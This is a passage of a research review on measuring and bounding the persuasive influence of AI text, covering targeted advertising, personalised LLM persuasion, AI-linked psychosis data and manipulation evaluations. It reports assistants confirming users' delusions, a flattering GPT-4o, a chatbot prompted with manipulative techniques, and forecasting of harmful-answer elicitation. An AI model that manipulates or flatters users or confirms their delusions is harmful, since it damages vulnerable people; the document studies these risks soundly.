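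### Advertisements matched to personality

The best-known evidence for targeting comes from three field experiments on Facebook, reported in *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion* (2017). Matz, Kosinski and colleagues could not give millions of people a personality test, so they used Facebook Likes instead. In an existing database of users who had taken such a test, people who liked "Stargate" tended to be introverted, and people who liked "Making People Laugh" tended to be extraverted.

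In the first experiment, 3.1 million women saw advertisements for a British beauty retailer that were written for either introverts or extraverts. Women whose advertisement matched their presumed personality were 1.54 times as likely to buy something as those whose advertisement did not. About 15 in 100,000 bought something after a matched advertisement and 10 in 100,000 after a mismatched one, so matching added one purchase for every 19,000 women. Matching made no difference to clicks.

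A second experiment matched advertisements for a crossword app to people's openness to new experience. People who saw a matched advertisement were 1.31 times as likely to install the app as those who saw a mismatched one. Both ratios exaggerate the gain from matching because they compare matched messages with mismatched ones. In the example with messages A and B, matched and mismatched readers differ by 12 points, but matching gains only 6 points over sending everyone the same message.

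Only the third experiment used an ordinary advertisement for comparison. This experiment promoted a puzzle game to people who liked similar games and who were, on average, introverted. The company's usual advertisement led 0.32 percent of them to install the game, and one written for introverts led 0.37 percent.

The marketing researchers Eckles, Gordon and Johnson objected in 2018 that these experiments were not properly randomised. Facebook's software selects which members of an audience see an advertisement, favouring those it predicts will respond. The people who saw matched advertisements may therefore already have differed from those who saw mismatched ones. Other advertising tests can have the same problem. The American Marketing Association's *Can You Trust Your Ad Data* (2025) describes a study that demonstrated this uneven delivery in a real platform test, and warns that the reported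 difference between two advertisements may not reflect their true effects.

The crossword experiment gives the objection some support. Among people low in openness, where matching had a clear effect, the matched advertisement reached 18,210 people and the mismatched one only 8,926. Among people high in openness, the two advertisements reached similar numbers, and those who saw the matched one were slightly *less* likely to install the app. Uneven reach might occur if the software picked more receptive people for one advertisement, but it doesn't prove that this happened.

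Other critics, Sharp and colleagues, argued that the original findings refute psychological targeting, which the researchers dispute in *Reply to Sharp et al* (2018).

Later experiments avoided the delivery problem by running surveys. Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) report in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* that messages personalised by ChatGPT were significantly more influential than non-personalised messages. The 1,788 participants were spread across seven sub-studies, an average of about 255 each.

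Some of this research measures how persuasive people think a message is. In *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024) showed ten real political advertisements from Facebook to 440 and then 804 people. People rated an advertisement more persuasive if its text suited their level of openness. In *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025) found that a pop-up warning did not remove this kind of advantage, so a developer probably couldn't rely on disclosure to cancel the effect of targeting.

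However, ratings of persuasiveness don't measure the influence we want to bound. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) cites experiments in which a chatbot talked with people about charity. Its emotional language and personality changed their trust and empathy but did not consistently change their donations.

### Choosing among tested advertisements

Political campaigns can target more simply by testing several advertisements to see which works best on whom. In *Quantifying the Potential Persuasive Returns to Political Microtargeting* (2023), Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues measured the gain from this method. According to the MIT News article *Study: Microtargeting works, just not the way people think*, more than 23,000 people first either watched one of many video advertisements for an immigration bill or a universal basic income, or were in a control group. The researchers then trained a model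 on the results to predict which advertisement would work best on which people.

They then showed more than 5,000 new participants the advertisement the model picked for them, the one that had performed best overall, a random one, or none. Targeting by a single attribute, such as party, was up to 70 percent more effective than showing everyone the best advertisement. Using up to three more attributes brought no further benefit.

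This is probably the fairest test of matching, because it compares targeting with the strongest general message and measures support for a policy. If the best advertisement moves support by 3 points, a 70 percent gain raises that to 5.1 points. But 70 percent is a best case, because the advantage differed a lot between the two policies and was smaller still in a second experiment, which simulated a less common kind of campaign.

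A verifier can correct for targeting of this kind if the experimenters recorded the same attributes that the persuader uses. Suppose that advertisement A moves Democrats by 5 points and Republicans by 1, while B moves them by 2 and 4. With equal numbers in each party, both advertisements average 3 points. Showing each party the advertisement that moves it more gives an average of 4.5 points, which the verifier can use in the bound. This works only for messages that someone has already tested on each group, so it can't be done for a message that a model writes on the spot for one reader.

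David Rand, one of the researchers, points out that businesses can target much more precisely than campaigns because they see who buys the product, while campaigns rarely learn how a voter's opinion changed. An assistant is closer to a business in this respect, because its users often tell it in their next message whether they agree.

### Messages written for one reader

Hackenburg and Margetts tested whether GPT-4 could write messages fitted to the reader. In July 2023, 8,587 Americans reported details such as age, religion, occupation and party. Most then read a message of about 200 words that GPT-4 had just written on one of four issues, using between one and nine of those details. Others read a message written without personal details or one written for somebody with different attributes, and a control group read nothing.

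All the figures in the table are effects in points of support compared with the control group.

| Issue | Written for the reader | Written for anyone | Written for a different kind of person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 8.0 | 6.4 | 8.0 |
| Sanctions on China | 7.3 | 11.9 | 4.2 |
| Support for NATO | 5.6 | 8.4 | 1.0 |
| Renewable energy | 0.4 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| Weighted average | 4.8 | 6.2 | 3.1 |

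On average, tailored messages did slightly worse than general ones, though the difference could easily be chance (P = 0.23). On China and NATO they did significantly worse. The rule that matching can't make a message less persuasive applies to a persuader who knows how each reader will respond, so these results don't contradict it. GPT-4's tailoring was guesswork, and Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that it may have relied on stereotypes that put readers off. Messages that used nine details about the reader were no more persuasive than those that used one.

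The last column shows how much the choice of comparison matters. Messages written for the reader had 1.55 times the effect of those written for someone else, almost exactly the ratio in the beauty experiment, though here the difference isn't statistically significant. The general message (middle column) did better than either, but an experiment that left it out might have led researchers to conclude that targeting works.

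The P-value implies a standard error of about 1.1 points for the average difference, so the 95 percent interval for the gain from tailoring runs from about −3.6 to 0.9 points. For digital privacy alone, the upper end is about 4 points. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, agreed with other researchers who cautioned against treating the result as conclusive. They had tested one model with one kind of prompt, and had written that their findings might be a lower bound on what models can do.

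Later evidence is mixed. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026), by Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, reports two experiments, with 658 and 642 Americans. Participants read short appeals for cancer charities, written by people or by GPT-4.5, and divided a 10-cent bonus between the charities and themselves. The writers tailored some appeals to a reader's age, gender, politics and religiosity. Personalisation helped only in the second experiment. In the first, the clearest result was that appeals tailored to a different kind of person did worse.

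### The debate experiment

The result most often cited in favour of AI personalisation comes from *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025). The researchers paired 900 Americans with GPT-4 or with each other for debates of about ten minutes on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. They assigned both sides at random. In some debates, the opponent knew the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and party.

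Compared with a human opponent who had no personal information, personalised GPT-4 raised the odds of higher agreement with the opponent by 81.2 percent (interval 26.0 to 160.7). This figure combines the effect of using a model with the effect of personalising. GPT-4 without personal information raised the odds by 21.9 percent over the same baseline, an increase not distinguishable from zero. Personalisation itself therefore raised the odds by about 49 percent (1.812 / 1.219), a difference that was only just significant (P = 0.04).

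The experiment also doesn't measure influence compared with reading nothing, because everyone took part in a debate. In every condition except personalised GPT-4, participants tended to end up closer to the side they had been told to argue, and they may have persuaded themselves by writing arguments for it. Some of the personalised model's advantage may therefore come from countering this self-persuasion, which doesn't arise when someone asks an assistant a question.

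Salvi and colleagues found no meaningful difference in writing style between the model's personalised and ordinary texts. They suspect the model chose different arguments for different people, but this has not been tested. People who had the same information about their opponents gained no detectable advantage from it, although they had only a few minutes to use it.

### Why the experiments disagree

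Some of the disagreement is about what matched messages should be compared with. They look more effective against mismatched messages or a human opponent than against a strong general message by the same writer. A persuader who can't target readers would send that general message, so a verifier has to add the gain from matching over it to a bound.

The kind of information used to tailor a message probably matters too. A model can infer little from a reader's age or party about why they oppose a carbon tax. The gain in the advertising experiment came from data on how similar people had responded to the same advertisements, while GPT-4 had to infer those responses from labels such as these.

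Conversations already adapt to the reader. If someone tells a chatbot that she opposes a carbon tax because she drives 60 miles to work, the model can answer that objection without a profile of her. The "unpersonalised" conversations in these experiments are therefore personalised in the way that may matter most, and the experiments test only what a profile adds to the reader's own words. This could explain why personalisation added only 0.43 points in the large British experiments. Argyle and colleagues also found no clear advantage for customised text, though their messages and conversations moved attitudes by 2.5 to 4 points.

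The debates left less room for such adaptation. GPT-4 wrote only one or two sentences at each of three stages, the first of which was an opening statement, so personal details may have been more useful there than in a seven-turn conversation. But about 150 people debated each version of GPT-4, and a barely significant result from groups that small often overstates the true effect. The British estimate deserves more weight for ordinary conversations about policy.

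No pooled estimate settles whether fitting the message to the reader breaks the bound. *A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) compares how persuasive models and people are, but it does not compare tailored messages with general ones.

A bound on the average effect of conversations about policy could therefore include an extra point or so for personalisation by demographic details, which is less than the difference in effect between two versions of GPT-4. A bound fitted to fixed texts needs a larger allowance, because fixed texts don't adapt to what the reader says. Neither allowance covers an assistant that remembers months of a user's conversations, since participants in these experiments had at most answered some questions or had one conversation.

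### Targeting vulnerable readers

A persuader can also choose the readers instead of the message. Matz and colleagues give the example of showing casino advertisements to people whose personality traits are associated with pathological gambling. This works even if the same message is best for every reader, as long as that message has a strong effect on a few people and the persuader can find them.

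Suppose that one person in 200 is prone to problem gambling, and that a text makes those people 20 percentage points more likely to place a bet this week without affecting anyone else. The average effect in the population is 0.1 points. If a casino sends the text only to the people prone to problem gambling, the average effect among its readers is 200 times as large. More generally, if a text moves nobody in the opposite direction and has an average effect of μ, its average effect in a group that makes up a share p of the population can be as high as μ/p. If the average effect is 3 points and the group is 1% of the population, that limit is 300 points, so it doesn't constrain the effect on a 100-point scale.

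Advertisements that discourage people from voting are a case of targeting by susceptibility. For *Targeted Digital Voter Suppression Efforts Likely Decrease Voter Turnout* (2026), Kim, Dahlke and colleagues used a browser tool to record the advertisements that 10,441 Americans saw in the six weeks before the 2016 election, then checked public records to see who had voted. Some advertisements urged people to boycott the election, while others gave false information, promoted third parties or attacked the candidate the reader was likely to support. Russia's Internet Research Agency had bought many of them, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Research shows social media advertising suppresses voting in targeted communities*. The buyers used keywords such as "Martin Luther King, Jr." to reach nonwhite voters.

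Turnout was 1.86 percentage points lower among people who had seen such advertisements than among comparable people who hadn't (65.89 against 67.75 percent). Among nonwhite people in battleground states who lived in counties where most residents were not white, turnout was 17.3 percent lower for those who had seen the advertisements than for those who hadn't. News reports often cite 14.2 percent, but as Wisconsin Public Radio explains, that figure compares nonwhite voters in those counties who saw the advertisements with white voters elsewhere who did not. It therefore mixes the effect of the advertisements with differences in race and place.

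The study is observational because nobody assigned the advertisements at random. *Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout* adjusts for 35 characteristics and, as a check, repeats the analysis on turnout in 2012, before anyone had seen the advertisements. These are sensible precautions, but Kim herself says that the messages are designed for communities that already distrust government and elections. People with that distrust might not have voted anyway, and the adjustment can account for it only if the data capture it well.

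The size of the estimate is another reason for caution. The tool recorded 59,771 suppression advertisements, about six per participant. In the randomised campaign experiment of 2020, an average of 754 advertisements per person barely changed turnout. The suppression study's national estimate of 4.7 million lost votes is close to 1.86 percent of *all* American adults at the time, so it would be too high if many of them never saw such an advertisement.

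Kim and colleagues are still right that experiments on average effects can miss serious harm to a small group. If advertisements lowered turnout by 17 points among 1 percent of voters, average turnout would fall by 0.17 points, which even the experiment with 2 million voters could not have reliably detected. Null results from ordinary campaigns don't rule out such harm either. Allcott and colleagues found that no effect of list-targeted advertisements on votes remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, but most presidential advertisements in that trial went to the party's own supporters.

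To bound this kind of influence, a verifier would need randomised experiments on the vulnerable groups themselves. Researchers could hardly justify sending gambling advertisements to problem gamblers or boycott messages to discouraged voters. They could test messages meant to protect these people, but the results wouldn't show how much a harmful message could influence them.

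## What do averages hide about the most affected readers?

Nobody can list the vulnerable readers in advance, and ordinary experiments put only a loose upper limit on how many there are. If a text raises the share of people who say yes by 2 percentage points, that result alone can't rule out that it moved 40% of readers from yes to no and 42% from no to yes. Asking people the same question before they read the text can lower the limit to a few percent. But severe reactions are probably thousands of times rarer than that, and opinion surveys don't record them.

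### What two group averages allow

Suppose 40 percent of a control group say they will get a vaccine, compared with 42 percent of people who read an article about it. The article may have persuaded 2 percent of readers and had no effect on the rest. Or it may have persuaded 20 percent and put off 18 percent. Both possibilities produce the same two group averages, so recruiting more people would not help distinguish them.

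Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, derives the tightest limits that such data place on the share of people a change has harmed. The reasoning for a yes-or-no outcome is short. A reader whom the article put off would have said yes without it, and only 40 percent of people would have. That reader also says no after reading it, as 58 percent do. The share put off can't be larger than either group. If $p_0$ is the share of the control group who say yes and $p_1$ the share of readers who do, then

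$$\max(0,\; p_0 - p_1) \;\le\; \text{share put off} \;\le\; \min(p_0,\; 1 - p_1)$$

The article therefore put off between 0 and 40 percent of readers, and persuaded between 2 and 42 percent. At the upper extreme, everyone who would have said yes without the article says no after reading it. That is hard to believe of any article, but the experiment doesn't rule it out.

The same uncertainty affects the persuasion rate, which Jun and Lee define in *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion* only for people who would not have acted without the message. If the article put nobody off, the rate is 2/60, or 3.3 percent. Without that assumption, it could be anywhere from 3.3 to 70 percent (42/60). *Bounding the Effect of Persuasion with Monotonicity Assumptions* (2025), which applies similar methods to television debates, describes the assumption that nobody is put off as the link between the average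 effect and what individuals do.

A verifier can't assume that a message puts nobody off. The flyer about the North Carolina bathroom law, for example, seemed to attract Black voters and put off white ones. Even if nobody is put off, Jun and Lee show that the upper limit on the persuasion rate is 100 percent when researchers don't know who received the message. If hardly anyone opened a leaflet, its average effect could be tiny even if it persuaded everyone who opened it and would have persuaded everyone else too.

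### What subgroups add

The similar effects of the 2016 advertisements on Democrats, Republicans and independents might suggest that few people reacted in an unusual way.

To see how little follows from this, suppose half of the readers of the vaccine article are young and half are old. The article raises the share who say yes from 10 to 12 percent among the young and from 70 to 72 percent among the old, so the effect is the same in both groups. Kallus's limits, applied to each group, imply that the article put off at most 10 percent of the young and 28 percent of the old, or 19 percent of all readers. This is much tighter than the 40 percent limit for readers not split by age.

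Knowing people's age improves the limit because age predicts their answers. When only 10 percent of a group would have said yes without the article, the article can't have put off more than 10 percent of the group. The improvement has almost nothing to do with the effects being equal. If the article had raised the share saying yes from 10 to 14 percent among the young and left it at 70 percent among the old, the limit would have been 20 percent.

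Low variation across subgroups shows that the average effect isn't concentrated in one of the groups the researchers measured. But if one reader in a hundred has a history of psychosis, and these readers are spread evenly across ages and parties, they could all react badly without any subgroup standing out.

The best predictor of someone's answer is usually the answer they gave a few minutes earlier. Suppose 40 percent of people say yes at the start. In the control group, 95 percent of them say yes again at the end, along with 3.3 percent of those who had said no. Among people who read the article, the figures are 96 and 6 percent. The overall share saying yes at the end is still 40 percent in the control group and 42 percent among readers, but the starting answers show that at most 3.6 percent of readers said no because of the article.

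Kallus also gives limits for ratings. In the earlier congestion charge example, the article raised the average rating by 3 points, and the ratings had a standard deviation of 25 points. If the ratings follow a normal curve, as many as 65 percent of readers could have lowered their ratings by more than 20 points. But if people's earlier ratings predict their later ones to within a standard deviation of 5 points in both groups, the limit falls to about 2 percent.

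A verifier could use the before-and-after ratings from the British policy experiments to bound the share of readers whose opinions changed a lot, without assuming that everyone reacted the same way. This is probably the most useful thing we can learn about individuals from persuasion experiments.

The limit would still be a few percent at best. Since 3.6 percent of readers may have been put off, the most harmed 1 percent could all have changed from yes to no. Kallus shows that the uncertainty disappears only if everyone with the same measured traits would give the same answer, either with the message or without it, and people are rarely that predictable.

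### Events that opinion surveys don't record

The harms that worry people most, such as a suicide or a psychotic episode, are much rarer than one in fifty. If none of the 42,357 people in the British experiments had suffered such an event because of a conversation, then by the rule of three, the 95 percent upper limit on its probability would be about 1 in 14,000.

That limit is valid only if someone looked for the event, but the experiments measured agreement with policies. A participant who became seriously ill the following week would appear in the data as a pair of ratings, or as someone who didn't return for the follow-up. Some of the 42,357 people were in the control group, which weakens the limit further.

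Even a properly measured limit of 1 in 14,000 would not reassure many people, because it would allow about 57,000 cases in a service with 800 million users.

### Signs of crisis among users

Developers and hospitals see far more people than experimenters do, and some have published figures since late 2025. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated how many weekly ChatGPT users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, of planning suicide, or of unusually strong attachment to the chatbot. With 800 million weekly users, that comes to roughly 560,000 people for psychosis or mania and 1.2 million for suicide planning, according to *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026), which asks whether "AI psychosis" should be a separate diagnosis.

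In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. A language model rated each relevant conversation for its potential to distort the user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. The potential to distort beliefs was severe if the assistant confirmed a delusion or supplied made-up information. In some conversations, the assistant called ordinary coincidences proof that relatives and the government were stalking the user.

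Sharma and colleagues use the word "potential" because a transcript rarely shows what the user came to believe. They separately counted conversations with signs that the distortion had happened. Some users had acted on a conspiracy theory that the assistant endorsed, and others regretted sending a personal message that the assistant had written for them.

Newer figures come from medical records. Researchers at Vanderbilt University Medical Center searched for terms such as "ChatGPT" in the notes of patients treated between December 2022 and April 2026. According to the preprint, *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*, three raters then read the notes and judged whether chatbot use had played a part in the patient's psychosis. Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026) summarises the published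 results, which appeared in October 2026. Aarhus University's *New research* describes a Danish team that searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients in a similar way but counted any apparent worsening of mental illness.

| Source | What it counts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Weekly users with possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% |
| OpenAI | Weekly users with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% |
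| OpenAI | Weekly users with signs of heightened emotional attachment | 0.15% |
| Sharma and colleagues | Conversations with severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076% |
| Sharma and colleagues | Conversations with signs of actually distorted beliefs | 0.048% |
| Sharma and colleagues | Conversations with signs of actually distorted actions | 0.018% |
| Psychiatric News | Mental health patients with psychosis linked to chatbot use (28 of 215,712) | 0.013% |
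| Aarhus University | Psychiatric patients with apparent harm from chatbot use (38 of nearly 54,000) | About 0.07% |

The share of conversations that distort someone's beliefs and the share of users affected have different denominators. If 0.048 percent of conversations distort someone's beliefs and the risk is independent each time, a person who has 100 conversations has about a 5 percent chance of being affected. If the same few people account for most of the cases, the share of users affected is far smaller. Sharma and colleagues looked at single conversations, so their data can't be used to distinguish between these cases.

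Such rare cases are also hard to detect. OpenAI explains that it has to accept some false alarms to find a useful share of the real cases. A detector that wrongly flagged one healthy user in 2,000 would flag 0.05 percent of users by mistake, which is most of the 0.07 percent reported for psychosis and mania. Sharma and colleagues, by contrast, think their counts of actual distortion are probably too low, because people who regret following an assistant's advice may never return to say so.

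### Prevalence is not effect

None of the figures in the table measures influence, because that would require knowing how these people would have fared without the text. OpenAI points out that symptoms of mental illness exist in every society, so any service with hundreds of millions of users will have many users who are ill. Some of the people who tell ChatGPT about a plan to end their lives may be safer afterwards because it directed them to help. The 0.15 percent includes both these people and anyone ChatGPT made worse.

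OpenAI estimates that an update to GPT-5 cut the share of responses that fell short of its standards by 65 percent in conversations about suicide and self-harm, and by about the same in those about psychosis and mania. Comparing how users fared before and after the update could help show whether the responses affect them, but OpenAI's results describe only the model's replies.

The hospital studies offer better evidence about cause, because clinicians had recorded how the illness developed. At Vanderbilt, chatbots were judged to have worsened existing symptoms in 64 percent of the 28 cases and rarely to have triggered them. Most of the patients (61 percent) were in their first psychotic episode. But the judgments about the chatbots' role came from clinical notes and used a scale that hasn't been clinically validated, and becoming psychotic may itself lead people to talk to chatbots more.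 The Danish researchers say their study doesn't document a direct causal link. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how psychiatric patients use language models, likewise concludes that such reports can suggest mechanisms but can't establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis.

Of the 28 patients at Vanderbilt, 24 appeared after May 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o, a model known for flattering its users. This timing suggests that the model may have contributed to the cases. However, more than half of the study period came after the release, when more people were using chatbots and clinicians had more reason to ask about them.

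The psychiatrist John Torous expected a wave of patients after reading about AI psychosis in the news, but it never came, according to Harvard's *What to make of AI psychosis* (2026). That is compatible with OpenAI flagging 560,000 people a week if most of them were already ill, were flagged by mistake or never saw a doctor. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who led the Danish study, suspects that many cases go undetected, since his team could find only those that staff had recorded.

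Treating users with a psychiatric diagnosis differently may not be enough to protect people. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) collected 185 accounts of harm from users and people close to them, and only 32.4 percent reported earlier mental illness. The people in these accounts aren't a representative sample, and a relative may not know someone's medical history. Still, a bound that held only for users without a diagnosis might leave out many of the people it was meant to protect.

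### Media reports of suicide

In one field, researchers have estimated the effect of text and broadcasts on a rare and severe outcome. Since the 1970s, they have studied whether suicides rise after the media report one. They don't need to randomise anybody, because a prominent story reaches a whole country on a known date and death registers cover everyone in it.

Niederkrotenthaler, Braun and colleagues (2020), in *Association between suicide reporting in the media and suicide*, pooled the better studies. After the media reported a celebrity's death by suicide, the number of suicides rose by 13 percent (interval 8 to 18), typically over the following four weeks. They found no clear association for general reporting on suicide, where suicides rose by 0.2 percent with each additional article (interval −0.3 to 0.8).

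Because suicide is rare, a 13 percent rise affects a tiny share of the population. An earlier meta-analysis estimated 2.6 additional suicides per million people in the month after a celebrity's death (interval 0.9 to 4.3). That would be about 156 deaths in a country of 60 million, but only 0.1 in a group the size of the British persuasion experiments.

No randomised experiment could detect such an effect. If 10 people per million normally die by suicide in a month, a trial would need about 26 million people in each group to have a good chance of finding an increase of 2.6 per million. Running it would also be indefensible. A verifier who relied on experiments would find no evidence of harm, whether or not the effect existed.

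The evidence that media stories about suicide can lead to more suicides is fairly strong, but results differed a lot between studies, and Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues saw some signs of publication bias. *Patterns of suicide mortality in England and Wales* found no apparent increase in suicides there after the actor Robin Williams died, although three other studies found excess deaths after the same event. Domaradzki (2021), in *The Werther Effect, the Papageno Effect or No Effect?*, reviewed 108 papers and concluded that most of the research supports a causal relationship, but that media stories can also protect people. The averages across all reporting may therefore combine the effects of harmful and protective stories, much as the average effect of the vaccine article could combine readers it persuaded with readers it put off.

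*The Werther effect of celebrity suicides* (Ha and Yang, 2021) found that suicides in South Korea rose by 16.4 percent within a day of reports of a celebrity's suicide, with stronger reactions among women and younger people. A bound fitted to the average of many countries would have been too low for these groups.

An assistant would be harder to study this way because each user reads a different text on a different day, so there is no common date after which to look for a rise. Updates are an exception, since they change the text for everyone at once. If a developer released an update in some regions before others, researchers could compare hospital admissions and deaths between them. With hundreds of millions of users, even an effect of a few per million might be visible, but they would need health records as well as the developer's data on who uses the assistant and how much.

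### Extrapolating beyond the worst case observed

When an event is too rare to count, statisticians sometimes estimate its probability from less extreme events. Engineers, for example, have to build dams for floods larger than any on record. Extreme value theory makes such estimates possible because, under fairly general conditions, the highest values in a large sample follow one of three types of curve, whatever the rest of the distribution looks like. Statisticians can therefore fit a curve to the highest values alone and extend it to values beyond those observed.

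Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, apply this idea to the outputs of language models. A developer may test a model on a thousand requests before release and then face billions. The model may refuse all thousand test requests, but each has some probability of getting a harmful answer if one asks often enough. Jones and colleagues call this the elicitation probability, $p$. They convert it to a score and assume that, among the most dangerous requests, the logarithm of the share of requests above a given score falls in a straight line:

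$$\psi = -\log(-\log p), \qquad \log P(\text{score} > \psi) = a\psi + b$$

They estimate $a$ and $b$ from the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line to larger numbers of requests.

Suppose the most dangerous request in 100 gets a harmful answer one time in $10^6$, and the most dangerous in 1,000 gets one 1 time in $10^4$. The exponent has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. According to the formula, it falls by another third each time the number of requests grows tenfold. The most dangerous request in 10,000 should get a harmful answer about one time in 460, and the most dangerous in 100,000 about one time in 60. The developer can predict this from a thousand requests, and may not have seen any harmful answers in ordinary use.

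In one set of tests, Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 requests for dangerous chemical or biological information to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 such requests. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time, but some misses were so large that the average error on a logarithmic scale corresponds to a factor of about 50.

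Fitting a normal curve to all the scores underestimated the highest probability 72 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the method that used only the top ten scores. A verifier uses a similar approach to the normal fit when calculating a persuasion bound from an average and a spread. Readers' reactions may not have the same kind of tail as a model's outputs, but the result is a reason to be wary of using the middle of a distribution to predict its extremes.

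A verifier couldn't forecast rare reactions in the same way, because the method depends on measuring a small probability for each request. Researchers can measure that probability by giving a model the same request thousands of times, starting from the same state each time, or by reading it directly from the model's calculations. But a person can read a message for the first time only once, so researchers see one reaction per person and have no list of individual probabilities from which to take the ten highest.

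Researchers could use the largest changes in opinion instead, but changes in an individual's ratings include a lot of random error. The ten largest would mostly belong to people who answered carelessly or changed their minds for reasons unrelated to the text. Extrapolating from these changes would forecast extreme survey answers. Forecasting suicides or psychotic episodes would also require evidence that they are the far end of the same scale as agreement with a policy, and there is none. The petition experiments couldn't even establish that changes in opinion go along with signatures.

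Jones and colleagues also assume the test requests come from the same distribution as the real ones. For readers, that would mean testing people who are as likely to be in crisis as the assistant's users. About one in 300 of the Claude conversations showed signs of severe vulnerability, and Sharma and colleagues found distortion was more common in such conversations. A paid survey about tax policy is unlikely to reach many people in that state or show how they behave in it.

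Forecasts of outputs can still contribute to a bound. If an assistant confirms delusions in at most one conversation in 100,000, then confirming delusions can cause harm in at most that share of conversations, however readers react. But this covers only the kinds of text that someone has thought to look for, and the bound can still be high. In the Claude data, 0.076 percent of conversations had severe potential to distort beliefs. At 100 million conversations a day, that rate would allow up to 76,000 cases of harm daily.

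## What kind of bound can the evidence support, and who relies on one?

Persuasion experiments can support a bound on the average shift in one stated outcome, for one version of a model and one population, for a few months. None of the companies and public bodies described below appears to rely on such a bound. They mostly compare models with people, other texts or earlier models, then judge whether the result is worrying.

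### Google DeepMind's threshold

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company adds safeguards. A model reaches the level for harmful manipulation if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" and this could reasonably lead to additional harm on a severe scale compared with a world without generative AI. The framework calls this level exploratory and does not define "substantially" as a number of points or people.

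There is also a lower alert threshold, which a model should cross before it reaches the level. If a model crosses this threshold, the company examines the risk more closely and draws up a response plan. A model that reaches the level generally needs a safety case, an argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, before public release.

That judgement depends partly on what other companies already offer. If a rival's public model is just as capable and has weaker safeguards, the framework treats the added risk of a new release as smaller. A limit that loosens when competitors' safeguards are weak can't bound how far text moves readers, though the comparison may be a sensible way to decide about one release. The newsletter frontierrisk, in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, also objects that the framework relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

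Google DeepMind does test its models on people. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes a study of 610 British participants. Some talked to a chatbot that had instructions to persuade them and a list of manipulative techniques it could use. The others read flashcards with common arguments for or against the same position. The chatbot changed beliefs and behaviour more than the flashcards did on most measures, but the results for Gemini 3 Pro did not differ significantly from those for the older Gemini 2.5 Pro.

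That last result is weak evidence that the two models are equally persuasive. The study had 421 people in its chatbot conditions. Even if that many had talked to each model and about 30 percent had changed their minds, the difference between the models would have a margin of error of about 6 percentage points.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reports a maximum odds ratio of 3.6 relative to a non-AI baseline. This is the same as for Gemini 3 Pro and below the alert threshold, which the card does not specify. The company has since expanded its reporting, and its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) has about 15 pages on harmful manipulation, including a section on independent external testing.

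### What an odds ratio of 3.6 means

The odds of an event are the share of people it happens to divided by the share it doesn't happen to. If 1 percent of people change sides after reading the cards, an odds ratio of 3.6 means that about 3.5 percent do so after talking to the model. A baseline of 10 percent becomes about 29 percent, and a baseline of 50 percent becomes about 78 percent. The same odds ratio can therefore mean a difference of 2.5 or 28 percentage points, and the model card doesn't report the baseline.

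The comparison with flashcards is a bigger problem for a bound. The cards are persuasive texts too, so the odds ratio doesn't measure influence compared with reading nothing. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) explains the method and extends it to nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Its results show how much the cards matter.

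Participants rated a position from 0 to 100, then either read one-sided cards or had at least five exchanges with Gemini 3 Pro, and then rated the position again. They also made choices that seemed to have real consequences. In the financial studies, for example, they divided an imaginary sum between a steady fund and a risky one and could then stake a bonus on their strategy. In the health studies, they compared two invented food supplements and could give up some of their bonus for a trial supply.

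The model did best in finance and worst in health. On one health measure, a model that was given a side to argue for but not told to manipulate did worse than the cards. Akbulut and colleagues point out that the health cards, which looked like reviews from a focus group, were unusually persuasive. A low odds ratio can therefore result from persuasive cards as well as from an unpersuasive model.

The outcome measures also don't record how far someone moves. Someone who moves from 49 to 51 counts as having changed sides, while someone who moves from 10 to 49 does not. These measures make sense if the question is which side people end up on, but their results can't be converted into a limit on how many points people move.

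Results in India differed from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 pairwise tests, so a model that stays below an alert threshold in Britain may not stay below it elsewhere. Akbulut and colleagues also conclude that results from one place or subject may not apply to another. They did not study mental health or companionship, where several of the worst reported harms have occurred.

An update could also take a model over the threshold between tests without anyone noticing. Google DeepMind decides whether a new version needs another full assessment partly from its size and its scores on general benchmarks. This kind of check might have missed the update that made GPT-4o more persuasive if the model's general benchmark scores had barely changed.

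### Measuring the text instead

Counting manipulative replies would be much cheaper than recruiting thousands of people. Akbulut and colleagues tried both. They had a language model look for eight manipulative cues, such as appeals to guilt or false urgency, in the conversations about public policy. At least one cue appeared in 30.3 percent of Gemini's replies when it was explicitly instructed to manipulate, compared with 8.8 percent when it was only given a side to argue for.

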